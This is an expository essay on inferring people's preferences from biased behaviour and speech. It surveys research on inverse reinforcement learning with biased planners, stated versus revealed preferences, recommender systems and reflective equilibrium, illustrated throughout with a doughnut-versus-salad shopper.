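It hardly matters who chooses the assumptions that almost everyone shares, such as that people usually try to get what they want, but disputed assumptions need the backing of some authority. Legislators already make a few of these choices. For example, they give customers a cooling-off period after a doorstep sale because they think people under pressure may buy things they do not want. But a law that applies to everyone cannot settle whether a particular woman who eats a doughnut every day is acting against her own preferences.

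The shopper has the best claim to decide that, since it is her lunch and her health. Her judgement is imperfect, because people notice biases in others more easily than in themselves. Letting her decide is also a normative assumption, and it leaves open when to ask her. This matters because on Sunday she would call the doughnut a mistake, but at the counter on Wednesday she might call the salad one.

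## Can a system learn a person's biases along with their preferences?

A system with an accurate model of the shopper's biases could correct for them. Nobody can list all her biases in advance, so several groups of researchers have tried to infer both biases and preferences from the same behaviour. This works to some extent if the researchers first limit which biases the system considers.

### One posterior for both

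Bayes' rule works in the same way with more unknowns. Each hypothesis now combines a reward function R with a description b of how the person plans, which can include false beliefs, impatience and carelessness:

P(R, b | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | R, b) × P(R, b)

To find the probability of a reward function on its own, the observer adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it.

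If b could be any planner, the prior alone would determine R, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. With a short list of planners, hypotheses that make the same predictions at the lunch counter can make different predictions elsewhere. Suppose the odds are again 2 to 1 that the shopper prefers doughnuts rather than preferring salad and giving in to the smell. The counter then starts taking orders by phone a day ahead. If she prefers doughnuts by 2 units, she orders a salad 12 per cent of the time. If she prefers salad and only the smell tempts her, she orders one 88 per cent of the time. A single salad ordered by phone changes the odds that she prefers doughnuts to 2 × 0.12/0.88, or about 1 to 3.7.

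The observer could draw this conclusion only because the list left out a third kind of shopper, who loves doughnuts but orders salad in advance because she likes to think of herself as healthy. Her choices would look the same. By leaving her out, the observer assumed that what a shopper wants when ordering in advance is what she really wants.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made inferences of this kind about people walking to a restaurant. Their list of planners allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation. In ordinary discounting, each extra day of delay reduces a reward by the same factor, so the passage of time alone never changes which of two future rewards a person prefers. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of d counts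 for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person would now rather wait the extra day, yet will take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

A naive planner does not expect this change of mind. When she predicts what she will do later, she discounts everything from the present moment. A sophisticated planner knows that she will discount from that later moment instead, and takes this into account when she plans.

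The walkers move around a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Her walk is inefficient whatever she prefers, because the other doughnut shop is closer to where she starts. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

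The same tastes can produce both walks. As a made-up example, suppose k is 1, a doughnut gives 10 units immediately and −9 a step later, and the café gives 7 units. The nearer doughnut shop is in a different direction from the café.

| Destination | Value from the start | Value one step from the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop, 3 steps | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.7 | |
| Second doughnut shop, 4 steps | 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.5 | 10/2 − 9/3 = 2 |
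| Café by the shortest route, 6 steps | 7/7 = 1 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| Café by the longer route, 8 steps | 7/9 = 0.78 | |

Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 1 unit in total and the café 7. Alice sets out for the café because it looks best from the starting point, but she changes her mind at the doughnut shop. Beth foresees that the shortest route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.5 to her at the starting point, so she takes the longer route.

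An observer can also infer the café's value from the walks. If the observer knows everything else and nobody acts at random, Alice's walk shows that the café is worth between 4.9 and 8 units to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 6.3 and 8.

Evans and colleagues gave their program much less information. It started with uniform priors over the value of each restaurant, the walker's beliefs about which ones were open, the strength of discounting and the amount of random error. It also had to infer whether the walker was naive, sophisticated or did not discount in this way. From Alice's walk, it inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not by too much.

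A false belief can also explain a person's behaviour. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been walking there without knowing it was closed. By the program's calculations, this was plausible if she strongly expected the shop to be open and liked noodles a great deal. If she knew it was closed, her walk gives no evidence about how much she likes noodles.

In the hardest case, the data were three walks by the same person, who got a doughnut twice and went to the café once. A program that allows only for random error infers a preference for doughnuts. The program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and that probability rose when the prior made very erratic behaviour less likely.

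### The human judges

The walkers were invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café, then rated explanations of a third walk. They rated temptation highest as the explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier walks. They more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, such as that the walker didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the second one better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. Most naive walkers would have done something else.

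For the three walks, 54 per cent of 50 judges thought that the walker preferred the café. This looks close to the program's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result is evidence against simply counting choices, which would have favoured the doughnuts, but it hardly tests the details of the model. Evans and colleagues also wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgement, which can be wrong in the same way as the program.

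### When the true bias is not on the list

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the truth. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer with a misspecified model can infer the wrong preferences by being wrong about the person's options, knowledge or plans. If someone walks to a closed café, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting may conclude that they intend to keep resetting it.

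One of their simulations concerns a writer, also called Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing raises it by an unknown amount R, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. After six days, an observer who allows only for random error is very confident that R is below 1, which would mean the task isn't worth doing. When she finishes, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the observer now attributes all her behaviour to random error. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that R is below 1. The first observer's mistake would matter most before the deadline, when a reminder might still help her.

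A program can predict a person's behaviour more accurately than another program but infer their preferences less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does 99 days of boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models this person as enjoying boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A program that includes the goal but makes two small mistakes about how the person pursues it predicts only 98 per cent correctly, so choosing between the programs by predictive accuracy would favour the wrong explanation.

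One could object that knowing the goal should improve finer predictions, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point out that similar expectations have been wrong before. Linguists think sentences have a branching structure, yet programs that predicted each word from the words before it did better than programs built around that structure.

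The available data make long-term goals even harder to infer. Online services mostly have short records of many people, and even when they follow one person for years, they record only what that person does online. They may record a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or job that the studying led to.

### Learning the planner from data

Researchers could let a neural network learn how people plan instead of listing people's biases themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a network that predicts a person's moves from a map and a reward function. Once the network has learned how the person plans, the researchers can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the predicted moves match the real ones.

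They had to restrict the planner to make this possible. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. That still allows the double reversal, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks and trained the network on those first. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to perfectly rational, so they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

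Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 8,000 random grids, with seven rewarding or harmful squares in each. In the tests where some rewards were known, they were known for 7,000 of the grids. The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents, six of which also made random errors. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by using the inferred rewards.

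| Method | Average of all twelve | Perfect planner | Naive discounter | Noisily rational planner | Naive discounter with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned planner, assumed near-rational | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
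| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect rationality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 points higher on average than assuming noisy rationality. But the network planned imprecisely. With a perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation reached 98 per cent and the learned planners only about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for demonstrators who made no random errors. Across all twelve demonstrators, though, the exact calculation did worse than the learned planners, because it failed badly with some of those who did make random errors.

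They also tried training the network and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. The resulting rewards were almost worthless, at 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version predicted 72 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's moves after the walls were rearranged, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this result.

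### Biases that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a system would gain from having the right model of a person's bias. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and compared an observer that had this model with one that assumed the person chose rationally apart from random errors. The second observer sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

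For example, suppose a new lunch counter opens three streets away from the shopper's usual one. The observer thinks its lunches are equally likely to be just as good as those at her usual counter or 3 units better. The shopper never considers anything beyond her own street, so the observer can't learn anything about the new counter from where she eats. But an observer who assumes noisily rational choice with β = 1 expects her to stay at her usual counter only 5 per cent of the time if the new one is better, and 50 per cent of the time if it is equally good. After one lunch at the usual counter, the observer's probability that the new one is better falls from 50 to 9 per cent, and after three it is less than 0.1 per cent.

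Chan and colleagues scored observers by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, so lower scores are better. In this example, the prior scores 1 bit whether the counters are equally good or the new one is better. After watching one lunch, the observer scores 0.1 bits if the counters are equally good and 3.5 bits if the new one is better. The average is 1.8 bits, so on average the observer would have done better not to watch her.

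An observer who understands a person's bias can learn more from biased choices than from perfectly rational ones. Suppose the shopper enjoys a doughnut either 2 units more than a salad or 2 units less, with equal probability, and the drowsy afternoon after a doughnut leaves her 4 units worse off. If she is far-sighted, she buys the salad in both cases, because 2 − 4 and −2 − 4 are both negative. If she thinks only about lunch, she buys whichever she enjoys more.

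The measure that captures this difference is the mutual information between the reward function R and the policy π:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Two equally likely tastes amount to 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the far-sighted policy, which leaves all of that uncertainty, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the short-sighted policy, which removes it. Chan and colleagues proved that, for any number of reward functions, perfectly rational behaviour can reveal nothing about the reward function while some irrational behaviour reveals it completely.

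In their random test problems, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion, seven of the eight, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. They found the same effect with a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four and revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because it went off the road to overtake the car in front when the reward for speed was high enough.

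An observer needs an accurate model of a bias to benefit from it in this way. But Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of bias and misjudged its strength often still did much better than one who assumed noisily rational choice. They used only simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the inferences against it.

Later results for the noisily rational model are more encouraging. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that estimating β from data on real people, separately for each kind of feedback, improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases. Chan and colleagues had used a fixed β of 10 for the noisily rational observer, which may explain some of the inference errors they found.

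The 2022 study also found that overestimating people's rationality can do great harm. Suppose the shopper prefers doughnuts by 2 units and has a β of 0.5, so that she buys a salad 27 per cent of the time. After each lunch, an observer who assumes a β of 3 shifts the odds between "prefers doughnuts by 2" and "prefers salad by 2" by a factor of about 400 towards the food she chose. If that observer starts undecided, they have a 27 per cent chance of being nearly certain of the wrong preference after one lunch. An observer who assumes too low a β learns too slowly, which is usually less dangerous.

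### Which errors are harmless

With unlimited data, a wrong β does no lasting damage of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this as part of a general account of which errors in the assumed planner matter. Let f be the planner the observer assumes, g the person's real planner and R* their true reward function. After enough observation, the observer settles on a reward function R′ with

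f(R′) = g(R*)

The error is harmless if R′ is close enough to R*. The weaker of two standards for closeness requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Observer assumes | Finds the right best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | the assumption is exactly right | never guaranteed |
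| Noisily rational choice | the person takes the best actions most often, and every action sometimes | the assumption is right except perhaps for β |
| Maximum entropy | no simple condition known | the assumption is right except perhaps for the amount of randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. The weaker standard allows many more kinds of error. The shopper could be forgetful, distracted or bored, and the observer would still learn which lunch is best for her as long as she buys it most often. The shopper who prefers salad but usually gives in to the smell does not meet this condition.

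Skalse and Abate were surprised to find that almost no model is robust to a wrong discount factor, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. In the earlier example, the shopper enjoys the doughnut 2 units more than the salad, but the drowsy afternoon, worth −2, reduces the doughnut's advantage to 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. An observer who thinks γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9 could explain the same purchases by assuming she enjoys the doughnut only 1.2 units more, since 1.2 − 0.5 × 2 is also 0.2. A system that used this figure with the correct γ would calculate the doughnut's advantage as 1.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6 and bring her the salad. Errors about where actions lead have similar effects.

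A prior sometimes helps. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm. But most restrictions on the possible reward functions change the results little.

These proofs cover only whether two reward functions are equivalent, so even a tiny error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors are. They compared how the reward functions rank policies rather than the reward values themselves, because when all the rewards are tiny, a function and its negative are numerically close even though they lead to opposite actions. They concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, so nobody should rely on a roughly right model without checking how it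 fails. This does not contradict Chan and colleagues' result that such a model is often good enough, because that result comes from particular simulations.

### People who are still learning

All these studies assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the system watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead considers a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer who assumes only that her average loss shrinks to zero can learn her favourite genre but not how much she likes the others. The proof uses a viewer who watches only thrillers, because she loses nothing whether thrillers are far better than everything else or all genres are equally good.

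If she is noisily rational and her estimates of the genres become accurate, the observer can estimate her preferences by counting how often she chooses each genre and taking logarithms. Suppose she likes thrillers 2 units more than comedies and β is 1, but she chooses at random for the first 20 films. After 100 films, thrillers should make up about 80 per cent of her choices, and the observer would estimate the difference at ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.4 units. After 1,000 films the share is 87 per cent and the estimate rises to 1.9, because her early random choices make up a smaller part of the record.

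### People who never choose perfectly

Some people never come close to the best choice, however long the system watches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines records from several imperfect people without assuming any pattern in their mistakes. Someone must first state how far, at most, each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function under which each person's behaviour stays within that limit.

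Suppose two colleagues have the same tastes. One always buys a doughnut and loses at most 0.1 units per lunch compared with the best choice. The other always buys a salad and loses at most 0.3. Salad is therefore at most 0.1 better than a doughnut, and a doughnut is at most 0.3 better than salad. Each new person can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining functions can all agree with the best behaviour even if nobody demonstrated anything close to it, as long as the demonstrations cover the possibilities well enough. They also constructed cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method becomes as small as one likes.

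A reward function that makes everything equally good always satisfies the stated limits, because no choice is worse than another under it, so Kim and colleagues add further rules for choosing among the functions that remain. Someone also has to set the limits, and whoever says that the doughnut buyer loses at most 0.1 units per lunch has already judged what is good for her.

### Language models as subjects

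Researchers now also infer the preferences of language models, which have an advantage as subjects because experimenters can tell a model what to care about, give it the same decision many times and check whether the inferred preferences match the instructions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 personas that gave different weights to the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment.

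The models played three games in which these aims can conflict. In one, each player has 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to both players. The contributor then loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6, so a model that maximizes only its own tokens won't contribute if it considers only the current round. But if the partner copies the model's last move, the token also brings back 0.6 in the next round, so the same model will contribute if it plans ahead, for a net gain of 0.2.

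An observer who assumed perfect planning could mistake the short-sighted selfish model for one that gives its partner's earnings negative weight. The far-sighted selfish model could seem generous to an observer who assumed no planning. In the last round, the far-sighted selfish model stops contributing, while a model that gives its partner's earnings more than 40 per cent of the weight continues, which helps the observer tell them apart. Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to five, along with the payoffs and the partner's strategy. They gave the models that strategy so that the observer would not have to guess the models' beliefs about it.

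They inferred the weights together with five features of how a model chooses. These are how reliably it picks the better option, how much it discounts the future, how often it considers only the current round, whether it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. With ω for the share of one-round planning and ε for the share of random choices, the probability of an action a is

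P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(a | full planning) + ω × P(a | one-round planning)] + ε / (number of actions)

Markov chain Monte Carlo then gives a joint posterior over the weights and the five features. The study returns to Evans and colleagues' approach of listing a few possible faults, which Shah and colleagues had tried to avoid.

Inferring preferences and faults together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. A description fitted to a model's choices in one game also helped predict its choices in the other games. Preferences inferred from fifteen simpler choice tests, most of them established in behavioural economics, did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. A model may choose generously when a test isolates generosity, but put its own earnings first when they conflict with generosity.

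The inferred weights broadly followed the personas, but they varied between models and games in ways that are hard to interpret. If a model with a generous persona contributes little, it may have failed to take on the persona, or it may have taken it on and planned badly. The first problem would call for a clearer instruction, and the second for better planning. Successful predictions in another game do not show which problem occurred, because they test the weights and the planning faults together.

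## Do people's own statements settle what their choices leave open?

When a person's choices do not show which of them were mistakes, an observer can also listen to what the person says. Someone who says "I wish I exercised more" seems to be calling their evenings on the sofa a mistake, and the shopper might say over her twentieth doughnut that she wishes she ate more salad. Her purchases left the odds at 2 to 1 that she likes doughnuts best rather than prefers salad and gives in to the smell, and her remark seems to supply the missing evidence.

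### A remark is also behaviour

Armstrong argues that speech is itself a form of behaviour. The observer in Theorem 1 knows the shopper's whole policy, including everything she would say about her lunches, and still cannot rule out any reward function. She might love doughnuts but talk about salad because her colleagues are listening. To use her remark as evidence, the observer has to assume something about when people tell the truth and know what they want.

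In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong starts from the normative assumption that the regrets people express are accurate, and asks whether a system could trust whatever people say about their values. He points out that people are biased, lie, mislead and leave things out. A program might learn to spot unreliable statements from examples that people have labelled true or false, but each label is another human statement. If someone says "I am not racist" and then adds "that was the truth", the second remark deserves no more trust than the first. If other people supply the labels, the program relies on their biases instead.

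An honest remark may also leave a person's preference unclear. Someone who says they wish they exercised more may mean only that they would like to be fit if it took no effort. All things considered, they may still prefer not to exercise.

### How much her answer counts

Suppose a colleague asks the shopper whether she wishes she ate salad instead. She answers frankly with probability h, and otherwise says yes because it sounds sensible. If she prefers salad but gives in, she says yes either way, so the probability of a yes is 1. If she prefers doughnuts, she says yes only when she isn't frank, so the probability is 1 − h. A yes therefore changes the odds that she prefers doughnuts from 2 to 2(1 − h).

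| Assumed frankness (h) | Prefers doughnuts | Prefers salad but tempted | Expected advantage of ordering a doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | +0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −1.33 |

Observing more doughnut choices would not change these odds, but hearing the person say yes does if h is above zero. The observer should then order salad if h is more than 0.5 and a doughnut if it is less. A no would be conclusive, because in this model nobody says no falsely. An answer that might embarrass the speaker is generally better evidence than one that earns approval.

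Asking her again may not help. If she always gives the respectable answer, ten yeses are no stronger evidence than one. An observer who assumed an h of 0.5 and treated the ten answers as independent would wrongly become 99.8 per cent sure that she prefers salad.

The observer could estimate her honesty by comparing what she says she ate with the till receipts. But a person can report every lunch accurately and still misjudge what she wants or why. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, rejects replacing data on behaviour entirely with people's stated preferences, because people often know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that the nachos look better, without knowing how they reached it.

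### "The JetBlue flight"

The way people phrase a request also reveals something about their preferences. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a traveller who asks a booking system for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. From the flight alone, a system might conclude that the traveller likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. The traveller could have said "the expensive flight" but mentioned the airline, which suggests that the airline matters more.

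Lin and colleagues assume that speakers have two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences for later. The probability of an utterance u, given a reward function R and the available options, is

P(u | R, options) = α × P(u chosen to get the right action) + (1 − α) × P(u chosen to describe R)

The number α measures how far the speaker thinks only of the present request. Suppose the traveller cares either about the airline or about luxury, with equal probability. Both phrases identify the flight equally well, so a speaker who only wants the right flight uses each half the time. A speaker who is describing preferences mentions JetBlue with probability 0.9 if the airline matters and 0.1 if luxury does. With α at 0.5, the probability of hearing "the JetBlue flight" is 0.7 if the airline matters and 0.3 if luxury does, so an observer who hears it becomes 70 per cent sure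 that the airline matters. With α at 1, the observer learns nothing from the phrase beyond what the choice of flight already shows.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers and gave one worker in each pair a secret set of preferences over flights. That worker described the flight they wanted, and the partner had to book it and then guess the best flight in later rounds. The model was 12 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of actions. But the workers had been assigned their preferences and earned points by making them clear, so they had no reason to lie, and nothing tempted them to act against those preferences. The evaluation also used the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best.

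### Which reactions count

Armstrong suggests that a system should learn about human emotions before it learns from human answers. He illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers offer more after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. In the third, the compliments, insults and offers are broadcast to the world.

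Armstrong regards the first reaction as a bias, the last as perfectly rational and the middle one as something in between, although in each case something other than the product changes what people will pay. He thinks we distinguish them because of the stories we tell about ourselves. In these stories, a few strong emotions such as shame and joy explain many different actions, and we dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks. A random number in a quiet classroom is unrelated to anything we consider important to us, so we call its effect a mistake.

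He therefore proposes first training a system to recognise the main emotions and stories, then letting it interpret what people say and ask its own questions. He admits that this training also depends on human labels, and that people's stories are inconsistent and vary between cultures. He claims only that some ways of asking people are better than others. He offers no experiment to support this, but it would explain why a wince at the lunch counter can seem more informative than a polite yes.

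### The smart pantry

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods the owner enjoys. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and manages it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the small bags always disappear, the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer gains nothing from this, because it makes money only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it.

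The pantry was designed to infer what its owner wanted, but it only predicted what the owner would eat. Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the data do not directly measure. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander records only how long each sound takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances. Similarly, a designer needs a psychological theory of how wants produce behaviour to infer wants from behaviour. More observations of the same kind improve the prediction of what the owner will eat, but they do not show what the owner wants.

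The problem also arises when a program learns from experts. Developers usually train a program that reads X-rays to predict what a radiologist would say, although they want the radiologist's best judgement. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. As far as Kleinberg et al. know, developers don't usually record how long the radiologist had been working, so a program can learn the errors radiologists make when tired along with their expertise.

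### Clicks and stated wishes

A 2022 study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues is the best evidence Kleinberg et al. describe of a gap between what people click on and what they say they want. Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after Agan and colleagues allowed for how much the content interested the user. Yet users said they valued posts from both groups equally.

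Agan and colleagues attribute the gap to quick, automatic clicking. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase people's bias towards their own group. These results are good evidence that haste affects clicks, but weaker evidence that the survey answers are what users really want. Few people would tell a researcher that they prefer posts by their own race, so the observer again needs a value for h.

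Morewedge and colleagues describe similar conflicts between what people want now and what they think they should want. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the site's algorithm recommends, though the study cited for this dates from 2009. In another study, Facebook users who were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reported greater well-being and used Facebook 22 per cent less afterwards. That result is more persuasive than a survey alone because their behaviour after the payments ended matched what they said.

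Surveying every user about every post is too expensive. Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying a small sample of users, learning how their behaviour relates to their answers, and applying the result to similar users. If 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes do not, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without surveying each owner.

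A designer can also compare kinds of behaviour. Clicking on an article is more automatic than finishing it or commenting on it, so clicks are a poor guide when they diverge from those behaviours. Giving more weight to the less automatic behaviour should reduce the bias, but won't remove it. To estimate what a fully deliberate person would do, the designer has to extend the trend from automatic to deliberate behaviour beyond the data, and needs a theory of whether it levels off or gets steeper.

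These corrections can help even when they are incomplete. People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top, and engineers improved search rankings by allowing for this tendency after eye-tracking studies measured it. But engineers could agree that a result's position was irrelevant to its quality. Kleinberg et al. define preferences in general as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and doubt that anyone can measure "true preferences". Their definition makes the normative assumption that what a shopper plans on Sunday should count for more than what the same shopper chooses at the counter on Wednesday.

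### Welfare from conflicting choices

To avoid taking sides, the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule in 2007 that works even when choices conflict. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the shopper always turns down a stale sandwich when she could have a doughnut, the doughnut is better for her. If she picks salad when ordering ahead and a doughnut at the counter, neither ranks above the other.

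The rule therefore stays close to what people choose, but it gives no guidance in the cases where a helper most needs it. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set aside some choices if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The choice of a worker who thinks her employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund could be set aside on this basis. The shopper's choice at the counter doesn't obviously qualify, since she knows what a doughnut is. Setting it aside because she was tempted would mean deciding that temptation is a kind of misunderstanding.

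Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued at about the same time that nobody can infer welfare from choices without assumptions about mistakes, and that economists should state theirs openly. With such assumptions, choices can reveal errors as well as preferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone chooses a bet that pays £10 if the next toss is tails over one that pays £11 if it is heads. If we assume that they want money and don't care which side lands up, the choice shows that they think tails is more likely, which is a mistake. We could instead suppose that they love tails and made no mistake, but few people would accept that. An assumption about the shopper's temptation would also let us separate errors from preferences, but far fewer people would agree with it than with the assumption about the coin.

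### Help with thinking it over

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want algorithms to help people work out their own answer. They write a person's error as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here D(X) is what the person chooses in circumstances X. D*(X) is what they would choose if they had all the information they could feasibly get at the time, understood it and thought carefully. Ludwig and colleagues call D*(X) the person's reflective equilibrium, a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for considered moral judgements.

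Economists who defer entirely to people's choices assume that ε is zero, meaning that people make no errors. Those who design nudges, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, assume that everyone errs in the same direction. Suppose two workers each save 3 per cent of their pay. On reflection, one would save 6 per cent, and the other, who is about to be evicted, would save nothing. If both accept a default of 6 per cent, the first worker saves the right amount, but the second worker's error grows from 3 percentage points to 6.

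Ludwig and colleagues prefer the Save More Tomorrow scheme, which Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. Of 315 employees offered a talk with a financial consultant, 286 accepted. After the talk, 28 per cent of them raised their pension savings at once, 56 per cent committed part of their next pay rise to savings, and 16 per cent did neither. One would expect such different decisions if the employees' circumstances differed.

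The case for doing this with software is less complete. Ludwig and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite a confusing court summons and two credit card offers. The results were much clearer, but they did not test whether readers chose better. Evidence from New York City suggests that clarity matters. There, 47 per cent of people summonsed for minor offences failed to appear in court, and a redesigned form reduced that by 7 percentage points. An observer who assumed that everyone who was absent wanted to skip court would have misread some of these people.

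They also report a randomised trial, with 2,070 Chicago police officers, of a training course that included practising decisions in a simulator. Officers who had the training used non-lethal force 23 per cent less. This shows that practice can change decisions. Most people would welcome the change, but the trial doesn't show that the officers came closer to what they would choose on reflection.

Ludwig and colleagues propose checking for reflective equilibrium directly by offering a small random sample of users further suggestions and different framings of the decision. If a user's choice stays the same, it may be the one they would make after careful thought. They call this test imperfect. A stubborn person would pass it, and so might someone the helper had thoroughly persuaded. A helper who dwelt on health and one who dwelt on pleasure could leave the same shopper with opposite views, each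 firmly held.

The consultant in Save More Tomorrow also shaped people's answers. His software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, and he had found that the average worker "shuts down and does nothing" when told to save that much. So he first asked each worker how much more they were willing to save, and unless the answer was above 5 per cent, he limited the proposed increase to 5 per cent. This was tactful and probably helped, but the workers' decisions partly reflect his limit.

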